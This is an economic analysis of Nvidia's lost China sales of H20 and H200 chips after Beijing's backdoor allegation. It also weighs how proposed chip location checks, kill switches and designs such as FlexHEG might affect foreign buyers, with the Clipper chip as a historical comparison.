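Nvidia's published revenue for China is a poor guide to the business it lost there, because it covers every product and is recorded by the customer's billing address. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia still isn’t sure if it can sell chips to China*, puts it at $2.8 billion for the quarter to July 2025, down from $3.7 billion a year earlier, even though Nvidia sold no H20s to Chinese customers in that quarter. Billing addresses also may not show where chips go. Customers billed in Singapore accounted for another $10.1 billion, and Nvidia said it almost always shipped those products elsewhere.

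The table below tracks the H20 and H200. Its figures for early 2025 come from the results Nvidia (2025) published in May, and the later ones mostly from Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) and *Business*, a chapter of its annual report. (Nvidia's fiscal year ends in late January, so its fiscal 2026 was mostly calendar 2025.) Information from the November 2025 call comes from a summary by the software company VectorShift. Information on Beijing's 2026 import decisions comes from James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) and a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

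| Period | What US rules allowed | What Beijing allowed or discouraged | H20 or H200 revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late January to 8 April 2025 | H20 sales without a licence | No backdoor allegation yet | Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales |
| 9 April to mid-July 2025 | No H20 exports to China without a licence | No backdoor allegation yet | $2.5 billion unshipped by 27 April; $4.5 billion charge; forecast loss of $8.0 billion in the next quarter |
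| Mid-July to 31 July 2025 | Washington reverses the block and begins reviewing licences | The CAC summons Nvidia on 31 July | No H20 sales to China in the quarter to 27 July |
| August 2025 | Licences for some Chinese customers; officials expect 15% of the revenue but issue no regulation | Officials press companies to avoid the H20 | Nvidia said $2 billion to $5 billion could ship by late October, but included none in its forecast |
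| September 2025 to January 2026 | H20 sales under licence; Trump says he will allow H200 sales, and case-by-case reviews begin in January | Regulators tell companies to cancel orders for another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D | About $50 million of H20 sales from August to October, per VectorShift; about $60 million in all under the August licences, per Nvidia |
| February 2026 | A licence for small amounts of H200s, with a US inspection and a 25% tariff | No assurance that China will admit the chips | No H200 revenue yet |
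| May to July 2026 | H200 sales under licence | Mainland deliveries still waiting for approval | Nvidia reported less than 1% of its $89 billion data-centre revenue, or under $890 million |
| August to October 2026 | H200 sales under licence, reportedly up to 100,000 chips per company | First deliveries approved case by case; most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland, according to James | Forecast: none. Actual: $2.4 billion |
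| November to early December 2026 | H200 approval still in place; new US export rules on 16 November | About 600,000 H200s wait in Hong Kong, according to The Express Tribune | Nvidia announces on 17 November that it has stopped shipping, and forecasts no sales |

Nvidia shipped some H200s to customers "based in China" before James reported the first deliveries to the mainland. Those chips may have gone to Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

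### What the US ban had already cost

The US licence requirement cost Nvidia far more in its first few months than the allegation could have cost in the three months after the summons. Nvidia could not ship $2.5 billion of H20s in April and expected to lose about $8.0 billion more from May to July, for a total of $10.5 billion in revenue. The $8.0 billion was a forecast, but it was roughly right about China, where Nvidia sold no H20s that quarter. The quarter ended four days before the summons, so the summons can't have caused any of this loss.

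Nvidia also took a $4.5 billion charge for H20s it had made or ordered and no longer expected to sell. It had first expected to write off $5.5 billion, according to Fortune (2025), but reused about $1 billion of materials. Adding the charge to the lost revenue would count many of the same chips twice, once at what they cost to make and again at what customers would have paid. Nvidia saved little by not selling these chips because it had already spent or committed the money to make them.

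A second buyer could reduce such a loss, though Matthew Bryson, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune that American customers would probably choose a better chip. But Nvidia (2025) reported in August that it had sold about $650 million of H20s to a buyer outside China, and it reversed $180 million of the earlier charge as a result.

### Upper and lower bounds

On 27 August 2025, four weeks after the summons, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s by late October if geopolitical issues eased. The US had granted some licences by then, so her range is a fairly good estimate of what Nvidia could have legally sold without Chinese resistance. Nvidia sold about $50 million. If the allegation caused the whole shortfall, it cost Nvidia between $1.95 billion and $4.95 billion in revenue. The upper bound for those three months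 is nearly 9% of the $57 billion of total revenue reported in Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025).

Extending the estimate to January 2026 roughly doubles it. Two quarters at $5 billion each, minus the $60 million Nvidia earned under the licences, leaves $9.94 billion. This figure is much more speculative because Nvidia never forecast $5 billion for the second quarter.

Kress also said that Nvidia could bill more if it had more orders, so $5 billion was not a strict limit on demand. An analyst could instead use the $8.0 billion that Nvidia had expected to lose from May to July, which would raise the upper bound for August to October to $7.95 billion. But Nvidia had since written off its inventory and reused some of the materials. Some of the spring orders may also have come from buyers stocking up before a ban.

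Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, gave a much larger figure. He told investors that China could be a $50 billion opportunity that year "if we were able to address it with competitive products", but US rules did not let Nvidia sell its competitive products there. A baseline has to reflect the export rules of the time, so most of the gap between $50 billion and Nvidia's actual sales is a cost of those rules.

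At the low end, the allegation explains none of the lost business. Beijing may have already decided to steer companies towards Chinese chips. If so, the backdoor allegation was only the official reason for discouraging H20 purchases, and the CAC would have found another without it.

These bounds are for revenue, and the lost profit would be smaller. After paying the US government 15% of $4.95 billion, Nvidia would have kept about $4.2 billion. Nearly all of this would have been extra profit if the chips were ones whose cost Nvidia had already written off. For newly made chips, at Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 72%, the profit after the 15% payment would have been about $2.8 billion. Nvidia had ordered 300,000 new H20s that summer, so the maximum lost profit probably lies between these two figures.

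### Which causes fit the timing

In November 2025 Nvidia blamed geopolitical issues and growing competition in China for the large orders that never arrived, according to VectorShift. In a passage of its annual report that doesn't mention backdoors, Nvidia says the Chinese government encouraged customers to buy from domestic competitors and discouraged them from buying, importing or using Nvidia's data-centre products, even those designed to comply with US rules.

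Competition from Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers contributed to Nvidia's lost sales, but it cannot explain why they fell so suddenly. Nvidia had at least $7.1 billion of H20 demand in the quarter to April 2025, counting the chips it couldn't ship, and sold only $50 million two quarters later, a fall of more than 99%. Customers rarely abandon a supplier that quickly because a rival's product has improved. Gordon wrote in August that the H20 was still ahead of anything Chinese companies could make, though Huawei was catching up and might soon offer something better than Nvidia was allowed to sell in China. Huawei's progress probably mattered more because it helped make Beijing's policy possible, since discouraging foreign chips does less harm when domestic ones are nearly good enough.

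The effect of Commerce Secretary Lutnick's remark about keeping China "addicted" is harder to assess. It came before the summons and gave Chinese officials a reason to resist the H20 even if they were sure it had no backdoor. A policy of keeping China dependent mainly gives it a reason to become self-sufficient, although a dependent country also has more to fear from a kill switch. No filing estimates the sales lost because of the remark, and it came too close to the allegation for sales figures to show their separate effects.

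An unsettled payment to the US government may have caused part of the delay. US officials wanted 15% of H20 revenue, but by 27 August they had published no regulation that required it. Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under its new licences by then. It warned in a filing that such a request could lead to litigation and raise its costs, Gordon reported, but it didn't say that the payment was holding up shipments.

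China's self-sufficiency policy seems to be the most important cause after July, because by 17 September the CAC had reportedly ordered companies to drop the RTX Pro 6000D as well. If Beijing would have turned against Nvidia's AI chips by that date anyway, the allegation cost Nvidia only about seven weeks of sales in a 13-week quarter. If sales of $2 billion to $5 billion a quarter were spread evenly, that would be roughly $1.1 billion to $2.7 billion.

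This calculation probably overstates the sales lost in those seven weeks, since Nvidia received its licences only during August. But it would understate the total if the September order was prompted by the same suspicion as the summons. A loss between zero and $2.7 billion seems more plausible than one near $5 billion. Even $2.7 billion would be about a quarter of the revenue Nvidia lost, or expected to lose, to the US ban between April and July.

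Proposals for chip governance features may explain less of the loss than the allegation does. The CAC cited the proposed US Chip Security Act, but Beijing might have alleged a backdoor without it, since Chinese officials had worried about foreign equipment long before the bill. Attributing the whole loss to governance proposals requires assuming both that the proposals caused the allegation and that the allegation caused the loss.

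### Evidence from the H200

Chinese authorities also restricted the H200. The Express Tribune attributes those restrictions to Beijing's effort to depend less on US technology, even as Chinese companies needed more computing power. This makes it more likely that Beijing would have restricted the H20 even without a backdoor allegation. But suspicion of the H20 could have carried over to the H200. The US licence also required each H200 to be inspected in the United States before shipment to China, which would do little to reassure a buyer who had read about hidden trackers in chip shipments.

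After Beijing relaxed its restrictions in August 2026, several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia's licensed sales to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Any loss in 2025 therefore seems to have come mostly from restricted market access, and little from lost trust. If Beijing had been convinced that Nvidia's chips contained kill switches, it presumably would not have let in even this many, unless it thought the risk tolerable for ordinary commercial work.

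The requirement to keep most of each company's chips outside the mainland protects the home market for Chinese chipmakers, but it would also limit the damage inside China if someone disabled the chips, so either aim could explain it.

Buyers who distrust a chip may still demand a discount. Kress said in August 2026 that H200 shipments were lowering Nvidia's overall gross margin. Such a discount could be the reason, but the 25% tariff is a simpler explanation. If customs officials valued the chips at their sale price, the tariff on $2.4 billion of sales would be $600 million. Nvidia had warned that it might not be able to pass the full tariff on to customers.

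The choice of baseline matters even more for the H200 than for the H20. Nvidia (2026) had assumed no data-centre compute revenue from China in its August forecast, so against that baseline the quarter's $2.4 billion was an unexpected gain. The 600,000 chips stored in Hong Kong suggest a shortfall instead. At an illustrative $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, a rough upper bound on what China's import restrictions were holding back. Nvidia's forecast was cautious accounting, not an estimate of demand, so the stored chips are the better guide to how much Beijing was blocking, though they do not show its reasons.

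Nvidia would not necessarily lose $15 billion either. Its reported H200 sales to Chinese customers from May to October would cover only about 130,000 chips at that price, so it is unclear who owns most of the stored ones. Nvidia has also been short of supply, and Kress expected this to limit sales until at least early 2028, partly because memory is scarce. If Nvidia can use the same memory in a newer chip for another customer, it could lose very little by giving up the sale of an H200 that has not yet gone into production.

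### Why Nvidia stopped in November 2026

Nvidia ended the H200 sales itself, and Kress, by then interim chief executive, did not explain why. The company also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*).

Several things had changed at once. Huang had resigned the week before, after allegations that included a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's China sales were facing heightened scrutiny as a result. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the US had issued new export rules the day before, and that Nvidia set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*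 (2026) quotes Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, on national security "making major changes in our marketplace".

Beijing was also still holding back large-scale imports. Any of these factors could have led Nvidia to stop, even without the backdoor allegation. The sales lost since November therefore do not belong in an estimate of what the 2025 allegation cost, unless new evidence connects them to it.

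The halt will barely affect Nvidia's overall results. Nvidia earned $107.6 billion from data centres in the quarter to October, and only $2.4 billion of that, about 2%, came from China.

### Costs that came before any mandate

China made its allegation while the Chip Security Act was only a bill, and no rule required tracking or shutdown features on the H20. If fear of such American features cost Nvidia $1 billion in 2025, Congress could not recover that money by rejecting the Act. A study of the Act should therefore compare future sales with and without it, leaving out the 2025 loss.

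Proposals can therefore do harm even if they fail. The CAC raised the issue of remote shutdown, which the bill did not require. A lawmaker who suggests a kill switch to start a debate gives foreign officials something to quote, and they may not distinguish between an idea in an interview and a requirement in a statute. Any single remark probably does little harm, but no study of a mandate would include it.

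A mandate could still do further damage even though Beijing is already suspicious, because a law is stronger evidence of American intentions than a bill. China could cite the law to extend a restriction that it might otherwise relax, as it briefly did in August 2026, or to justify a formal cybersecurity review. Only part of the damage has already happened, and nobody knows how large a part.

### What a new feature could still lose in China

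Nvidia forecasts no H200 sales to China for November to January. If a new governance feature led Beijing to ban the chip outright, that forecast would not change. But the feature could reduce the chance that sales return later.

Losing even a fairly small chance of renewed sales in China could cost Nvidia more than the engineering would. Nvidia had expected no sales from China for August to October 2026 and then sold $2.4 billion. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that there is a 20% chance of sales resuming at that rate and a location check would cut it to 10%. The expected loss would be $240 million of revenue a quarter, or $960 million a year. Even after subtracting the cost of making the chips, this would be many times CSIS's highest estimate for the verification servers, $12.5 million a year.

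It is also unclear whether a location check would help or hurt Nvidia's sales in China. Nvidia's annual report says that returning to China's data-centre market would require a product acceptable to both the US and Chinese governments. A location check could make Washington more willing to approve a sale but Beijing less willing to admit the chip.

Nvidia has other business in China to protect. In the quarter to July 2025, it billed Chinese customers $2.8 billion for products other than the H20. Chinese officials and customers could extend their suspicion to those products even if the Chip Security Act exempts them.

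Before estimating the remaining loss at zero, an analyst should also ask why sales stopped. If an export ban or industrial policy stopped them, a new feature would reduce sales little further. But if suspicion of American control was part of the reason, an estimate of zero would leave out the cost the analyst is trying to measure.

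## How suspicion of remote control affects buyers outside China

About $105 billion of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October 2026 came from outside China. Much of that presumably came from data centres in the United States, which the Chip Security Act would not cover. Even if only a third came from exported chips, losing 7% of those sales would cost Nvidia as much revenue as losing every H200 sale to China that quarter. So far there is little public evidence that suspicion of governance features has cost Nvidia any sales outside China.

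### From a feature to a lost sale

A vendor loses a sale over a feature only if the buyer hears about it, forms a view of what it can do, decides how much harm that could cause, and finds something else to buy. The buyer can then buy anyway, wait, demand better terms or switch.

TechNet, an American technology trade group, argues that foreign governments might restrict American hardware or require locally controlled alternatives merely because they believe Washington can see into their data centres, even if a location check collects no user data. The H20 case makes this plausible, but TechNet doesn't name a government outside China that has done either over AI chips.

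A suspicious buyer might still go ahead because the expected loss can be small compared with the price of the chips. Suppose a state-backed company wants 10,000 chips at $25,000 each, or $250 million in total. It sees a 1% chance that the US government will one day disable them, which would cost it $500 million in useless equipment and lost business. The expected loss is then $5 million, or 2% of the purchase price.

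expected harm = probability of interference × loss if it happens

The expected harm is $5 million, which is $500 a chip or 2% of the price. The company might well ask for a $500 discount, but it should switch only if the alternative costs less than $5 million extra. If the best rival chip cost the same and ran half as fast, the company would need 20,000 of them, which would cost an extra $250 million before electricity. Switching would then make sense only if the company put the chance of a shutdown above 50%.

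How likely a shutdown must be before a buyer would switch depends heavily on the assumptions. If a rival chip were almost as good and switching cost only $10 million, a 2% chance would be enough. A defence ministry that expected a shutdown to do $10 billion of damage would switch even to the half-speed chip if the chance were 2.5%.

The company should count only the suspicion that the feature adds. If it already saw a 0.8% chance of interference because Nvidia writes the firmware, and the feature raised this to 1%, the feature would add just $1 million of expected harm. The company should also allow for the risk that the rival's government interferes with the rival's chips.

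The loss in this formula is usually small for a check that only locates the chip. Commercial data centres rarely keep their addresses secret, so the main harm would come from false alarms or from buyers' fear that the check will lead to harsher controls.

### Which buyers are most exposed

American cloud companies with data centres abroad have the least to fear from a US kill switch, because the US government can already give them orders directly. They also have their own reasons to track chips. Alphabet reportedly tracks its in-house AI chips across all its data centres to guard against theft (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). These companies are more likely to worry about false alarms, since CSIS points out that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, and a chip that is switched off can't answer a query.

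Foreign customers of American cloud companies may be warier. A German hospital that rents Nvidia chips from an American cloud company might not care where the chips are, but it could object if the company had to report what its customers were computing. In DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, warned that the version of the act then going before the House committee raised the possibility of "workload verification methods". He thought even hinting at such a requirement would worry buyers in friendly countries.

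State-backed projects in the Gulf and Asia are more exposed. Many need a US licence to buy advanced chips, so Washington already has leverage over their future orders. A kill switch would extend that leverage to chips they have already installed. They might also face the strictest checks, because the Secretary of Commerce could vary the requirements by region, and CSIS names the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia as key hubs for diversion. CSIS suggests that buyers in Asia, the Middle East and parts of Europe may increasingly look for suppliers that offer more sovereignty, but it cites no AI-chip purchase where this happened.

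Some people in importing countries would accept strong governance features if they were managed differently. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) supports chip-level attestation and even the sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues proposed, but wants a multilateral body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, also warns that restricting access to AI without a governed alternative would send demand to providers outside Western rules. This is one adviser's academic paper, not Brazilian purchasing policy, but it suggests that some buyers would object more to American control of a feature than to the feature itself.

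Operators of data centres with no internet connection would need another form of proof. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund that supports the bill, notes that they could use on-site audits or company attestations.

However, Commerce may not accept company attestations. For *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose team compared five kinds of location verification. The team concluded that only physical inspections and timed replies are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. If Commerce agreed, an offline site, which could not send timed replies, would have to admit inspectors. The team also simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any of them.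 A ministry that disconnected its servers for security reasons may also find a visiting inspector more intrusive than a query over the internet. Such a ministry is the kind of buyer that expects a shutdown to do the most damage.

### What buyers have done so far

Buyers outside China seem to mention tracking or kill switches in AI chips very rarely in public purchasing decisions. No clear case has surfaced of one rejecting an American AI chip for that reason in 2025 or 2026. This is only weak evidence that buyers don't mind, because the Act is not yet law, most large contracts are private, and a buyer with doubts has little reason to publish them. Public information is especially scarce for the Gulf and Asia.

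Flynn's examples of allies losing confidence in American technology are about software. He mentions countries that want to replace American programs with open-source ones and others that have banned some American software from government use. He also reports that allies have told American vendors not to bother applying for contracts, but doesn't name the allies or the products. A government can often replace an office program with a free alternative, one department at a time, but it has no free alternative to an AI chip.

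Europe is a better test, because its leaders openly want to depend less on American technology and are also arranging to buy a lot of computing power. ABC News' *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative* (2026) describes a June package meant to reduce reliance on American and Asian technology companies. A month later, Adshead wrote in *Data dive* (2026) that the US had shown it could wield an AI "kill switch", while the EU and UK were introducing a wave of measures to build up their own technology. That worry is about American control of AI in general, and a buyer could have it about a cloud account as easily as a chip.

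At the end of July the EU invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. Four would have at least 75,000 AI accelerators each, and three would have at least 100,000 each, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). All seven would have at least 600,000 chips in total, which would cost $15 billion at $25,000 each. The EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, wants the sites to provide "world-class sovereign AI computing infrastructure".

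But sovereignty here still allows American chips. The tender doesn't exclude American technology companies or require a later move to European-designed processors, according to Creatives Unite's *EU opens bidding for up to seven AI Gigafactories*. Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the chips "remain American". By November, tougher performance requirements were pushing bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive chips, according to Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026).

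Much of the European argument is about who runs the data centres. In March, KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, and a partner organisation urged the EuroHPC JU to reject any consortium dominated by a non-European cloud provider. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the final tender still lets global cloud companies act as anchor customers, and that some of their services may fall outside the sovereignty conditions.

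The chips have probably caused less trouble because Europe has no alternative. The EU's supercomputer Jupiter runs on 24,000 Nvidia chips. Rhea1, a European-designed processor meant for Jupiter's expansion, reached testing only in September 2026 and depends on TSMC's factory in Taiwan, according to Daily Baltic's *Europe’s chip sovereignty claim rests on illusions* (2026). Rhea1 is a general-purpose server processor, so it could not replace Nvidia's accelerators. CSIS suggests that chipmakers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Israel could gain customers by seeming more neutral, but for now they would struggle to fill an order for 100,000 accelerators.

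European buyers therefore seem to suspect remote control but buy the chips anyway. This doesn't show that they would accept a mandatory American check on the same terms. They might insist on European auditors, or buy from Nvidia now while funding a rival to be ready in the 2030s.

### Could Chinese rivals sell "tracking-free" chips?

ITI (2025) makes the most specific prediction about where lost customers would go. In a September 2025 letter to congressional leaders, it argued that the Chip Security Act would let Chinese chipmakers market their products as "tracking-free". It said American allies would then have to choose between faster American chips and Chinese ones that they might perceive as more secure and private. Flynn repeated the argument in his article before the House committee's vote.

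The marketing part of this is plausible, because such an advertisement would cost a Chinese vendor almost nothing and could quote the Act, an American law. But the vendor would win the order only if its chips were good enough, it had enough of them to export, and the customer trusted China at least as much as the United States.

ITI's evidence on supply is an August 2025 Financial Times report that China was trying to triple its AI chip output. Tripling output would matter greatly, but it does not show how many chips would be left for export. Neither the letter nor Flynn's article estimates that number or names a foreign customer who has chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones.

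Demand inside China suggests that China has few of its own chips to spare for export. Chinese companies bought H200s in 2026 despite Beijing's limits on imports. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In September 2026, *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) used Chinese government records and trade data to show that restricted Nvidia chips were still arriving, including through universities and Southeast Asian traders. Companies would have little reason to pay smugglers if they could easily buy equally good chips at home. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also says that China lacks the capacity to meet world demand, though it supports the bill and gives no figure.

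None of this measures Chinese exports directly. Beijing could send chips abroad for political influence even while its own companies went short, and it could subsidise the price. A few thousand chips might be enough for a small country's government data centre, but filling the EU's gigafactories would take at least 600,000 chips as fast as the ones the EU expects, or 1.2 million half as fast.

The performance gap is probably wider outside China than inside it. In China, domestic chips compete with the H200, but a buyer in Europe can order newer Nvidia chips. The GH200 chips in Jupiter belong to the same generation as the H200. The commentary that Daily Baltic summarises puts them about 25 times below Nvidia's latest generation, Vera Rubin, though such multiples depend heavily on the task. A Chinese chip that matched the H200 could therefore compete well in China and still be a poor substitute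 in Europe.

Buyers would also have to believe the label. A customer who can't rule out a hidden feature in an American chip can't rule one out in a Chinese chip either, and TechNet acknowledges that concerns about the security of Chinese technology remain high. A government that distrusts both countries might simply buy fewer chips, or choose whichever supplier would do it less harm in a dispute, which for some governments could well be China.

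ITI also points out that Chinese AI companies are courting governments in developing countries. This is a challenge to American AI developers, but it is much weaker evidence of a threat to American chipmakers. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American infrastructure gives Chinese models a platform to spread. A ministry that adopts a Chinese model might still run it on Nvidia's hardware, so an American AI developer could lose a customer while Nvidia gains one.

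The "tracking-free" argument is therefore weak today for large buyers who need the fastest chips. It is stronger for small government projects in countries that already buy Chinese telecoms equipment, and for orders several years from now, when Chinese factories may have chips to spare. In the meantime, American vendors seem more likely to have to give discounts, undergo audits and accept delays because of suspicion than to lose whole contracts.

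### Which designs would worry buyers least

The table compares the location check that the Chip Security Act could require with two other designs, which show how much the details matter. Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's optional software for monitoring large numbers of chips. Petrie and colleagues proposed the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), a sealed enclosure with its own monitoring processor.

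| Design choice | Fleet Intelligence | Timed location check under the Act | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it stop the chip? | No | No | Yes, if its rules say so or an update is overdue |
| Who decides to use it? | The customer | The US Commerce Department | Anyone from the owner to a group of states |
| Who receives the data? | The customer and Nvidia's cloud service | The vendor, with some reports to Commerce | Whoever the rules allow, often as a bare conclusion |
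| Who can inspect it? | Anyone can read the code of the monitoring program | Depends on the vendor | Everyone, if the design is fully open |
| Which chips does it cover? | Those the customer enrols | Exported AI chips for data centres | Whichever chips the parties agree on |
| Engineering cost | Nvidia has already built it | About $1 million, plus up to $12.5 million a year | Years of development, with no published price |

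Whether a feature can disable the chip probably matters most, because a shutdown would do far more harm than revealing an address. Designers can easily leave out the ability to disable, since a timed check doesn't need a circuit that can stop the chip.

The Act could reassure foreign buyers more by banning kill switches outright. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund states that the Act "explicitly forbids" them, but a foreign buyer's lawyer would notice that the clause the Fund quotes does not ban them. A ban would require no engineering work, although a later Congress could repeal it.

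Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence suggests that customers will accept a lot of monitoring if they choose it themselves. Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". It reports power use, temperature, errors and how busy each chip is. It can also indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Nvidia developed it with feedback from early users, including the computing companies Lambda and IREN, and now offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data-centre chips.

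These customers give Nvidia much more information than a location check would. The Fund similarly points out that patterns of power use could reveal when a company is training a model. But Fleet Intelligence is optional and warns customers of failing chips, so their choice to install it is weak evidence of how a foreign ministry would react to an American order to do so.

The software is also nearly useless against smugglers, because it is optional and they would not install it. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* therefore argues for a mandatory, standardised version. This would take more engineering, because it would have to work even when users try to cheat. Fleet Intelligence's firmware attestation, for example, works only on the two newest generations of chips and not on the generation that includes the H100 and H200. Other developers have demonstrated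 location checks on the H100, so more work could probably overcome this limitation.

Buyers may also care who holds the data. The Fund says companies would keep it and would tell the authorities only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June 2026 amendment is less reassuring, because Commerce could keep its own record of chips abroad. Some foreign buyers may see little difference between company and government records, since the US government can demand records from an American company.

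A vendor could instead let a trusted organisation in the buyer's region run the servers and pass on only a yes or no. A second network of servers might cost as much as the first, which is up to $12.5 million a year on CSIS's figures. At $25,000 a chip and Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 72%, the vendor could cover that by keeping one order of 700 chips a year that it would otherwise lose. The US government would also have to trust the organisation, which may be the harder condition to meet.

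Publishing code eases suspicion only about the parts that people can inspect. Nvidia has published the code of the program that customers install for Fleet Intelligence, so they can check what it collects, and the program can't change a chip's settings. Publishing this code doesn't let customers inspect the chip's own firmware, where a suspicious buyer would expect a backdoor to be.

FlexHEG is more transparent than Fleet Intelligence and potentially much more powerful. Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open source, and would keep the tamper-response mechanism separate from the monitoring processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Yet they also suggest that the processor could block the chip unless its owner installed a firmware update about every three months. An offline site could bring the update in by hand, but it would still depend on whoever issued it. How a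 buyer felt about FlexHEG would depend largely on who controlled the rules.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III*, suggest ways for rival countries to trust the same device. They could review an existing design together, create a new one, or have two blocs each supply a monitoring processor. With two processors, the chip might lock if they disagreed, so neither bloc could secretly use a backdoor in its own. However, a fault in either processor could also stop the chip. Aarne and Petrie illustrate the expense with a rise in overhead from 5% to 10%, which on a $25,000 chip would be from $1,250 to $2,500. A location check, by comparison, would cost about $12.50 a year.

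They also propose taking apart or closely testing about one finished device in every 1,000. If a saboteur altered *n* devices, the chance of testing at least one of them would be:

chance of detection = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

That sampling gives a 63% chance of detecting tampering if 1,000 devices are altered, but only about 10% if 100 are. Aarne and Petrie would assign devices to customers at random so that a saboteur could not aim a small altered batch at a particular country. Testing samples against the approved design would not reveal a weakness in the design itself, because every device would match it. Aarne and Petrie would therefore have the countries justify each design choice to one another, which is slow and requires much cooperation between governments that distrust each other.

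The remaining choice is which chips to cover. The Chip Security Act would apply only to exports, so a company in Dubai would have to prove where its chips were while a competitor in Texas would not. A foreign buyer could reasonably conclude that Washington would not want the feature in its own data centres. If every chip ran the same code, American banks and cloud companies would have their own reasons to look for flaws in it and would probably oppose a kill switch. Covering every chip would also require more servers, and it would not fully reassure foreign buyers, since a government could still choose to switch off only the chips abroad.

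## What earlier disputes over trust and export rules cost

Buyers outside China have had little time to react to governance features on AI chips, so people predicting lost sales often look to older disputes. CSIS cites two, the Clipper chip of the 1990s and the 2025 argument over American control of the F-35 fighter, and Nvidia also cites Clipper to argue against kill switches. Two others are at least as relevant: the 2013 disclosures of American surveillance and the strict export rules that Congress imposed on commercial satellites in 1999. People predicted or claimed large losses in all four cases, but the evidence for those losses is much weaker than the predictions suggest.

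### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls strongly but let the police listen with a court order. Each chip had its own secret key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it, an arrangement that became known as key escrow. During a call, the chip transmitted its serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Officials who had tapped the line could read the serial number, obtain both halves of the chip's key from the agencies, and use them to decrypt the conversation.

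The scheme was voluntary, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report that Congress ordered. Private customers could use any other encryption, and even federal agencies could choose something else.

Few buyers chose the Clipper chip. According to Crypto Museum, the only product that contained it was an AT&T telephone encryptor. AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 encryptors by early 1996, but that total includes four models, two of which had no Clipper chip. The model that relied on Clipper alone went mainly to the US government.

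The forecasts from this period are large, but most concern the export controls on encryption, not Clipper. Those controls made it hard for American companies to sell strong encryption abroad. The National Research Council collected several industry figures, including a survey that found $160 million of known losses in 1993 and a warning that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. Another industry group expected the controls to put up to $60 billion of computer-system sales at risk in 2000. The figures vary so widely partly because the groups counted different things. If a customer rejects a $10,000 computer system because its $100 encryption program is too weak, the loss could be counted as $100 or $10,000.

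The Council could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It called the idea of a lost sale "intrinsically soft". A foreign customer might exclude an American vendor from bidding because export licences take too long or because American products cost too much, and the vendor might never hear about the contract. Nvidia would have the same difficulty identifying lost sales if a foreign ministry quietly left it off a list of suppliers.

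The Economic Strategy Institute estimated in 1998 that export controls could cost the US up to $96 billion over five years, and that key escrow would raise this to $140 billion, a difference of $44 billion, or $8.8 billion a year. Jonathan Gregg reported the figures in the online publication The Netly News, and McCullagh (1998) forwarded his article to a mailing list in *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs*. Gregg contrasts the total with a Congressional Budget Office estimate that mandatory escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) relays the low end of the Institute's range, at least $35 billion over five years.

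The Institute's annual figure for escrow is 29 times the size of the whole US encryption market, which a market researcher quoted by Washington Technology (1997) put at roughly $300 million a year. The Institute's figure is possible, since vendors often build encryption into larger products and also sell abroad, but nearly all of the predicted loss must have come from computers and software that customers bought mainly for reasons other than encryption.

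Nobody seems to have measured what Clipper cost. CSIS writes that American technology companies suffered commercial losses, but gives no figure. The export controls probably cost them sales, but those losses would have happened without Clipper. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* cites a 1998 report by a presidential advisory group, which said that cryptography companies in Germany, Switzerland, Canada, Russia and Israel had benefited from American policy.

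The forecasts still had a large political effect. Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven people involved in the dispute, including former officials, and concluded that the government dropped key escrow in about 1997 mainly because industry argued that it would shut American companies out of foreign markets. New America describes a flaw that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found in 1994 as the "final death blow". Both accounts may be right, because the government kept pursuing other forms of key escrow after the chip had failed.

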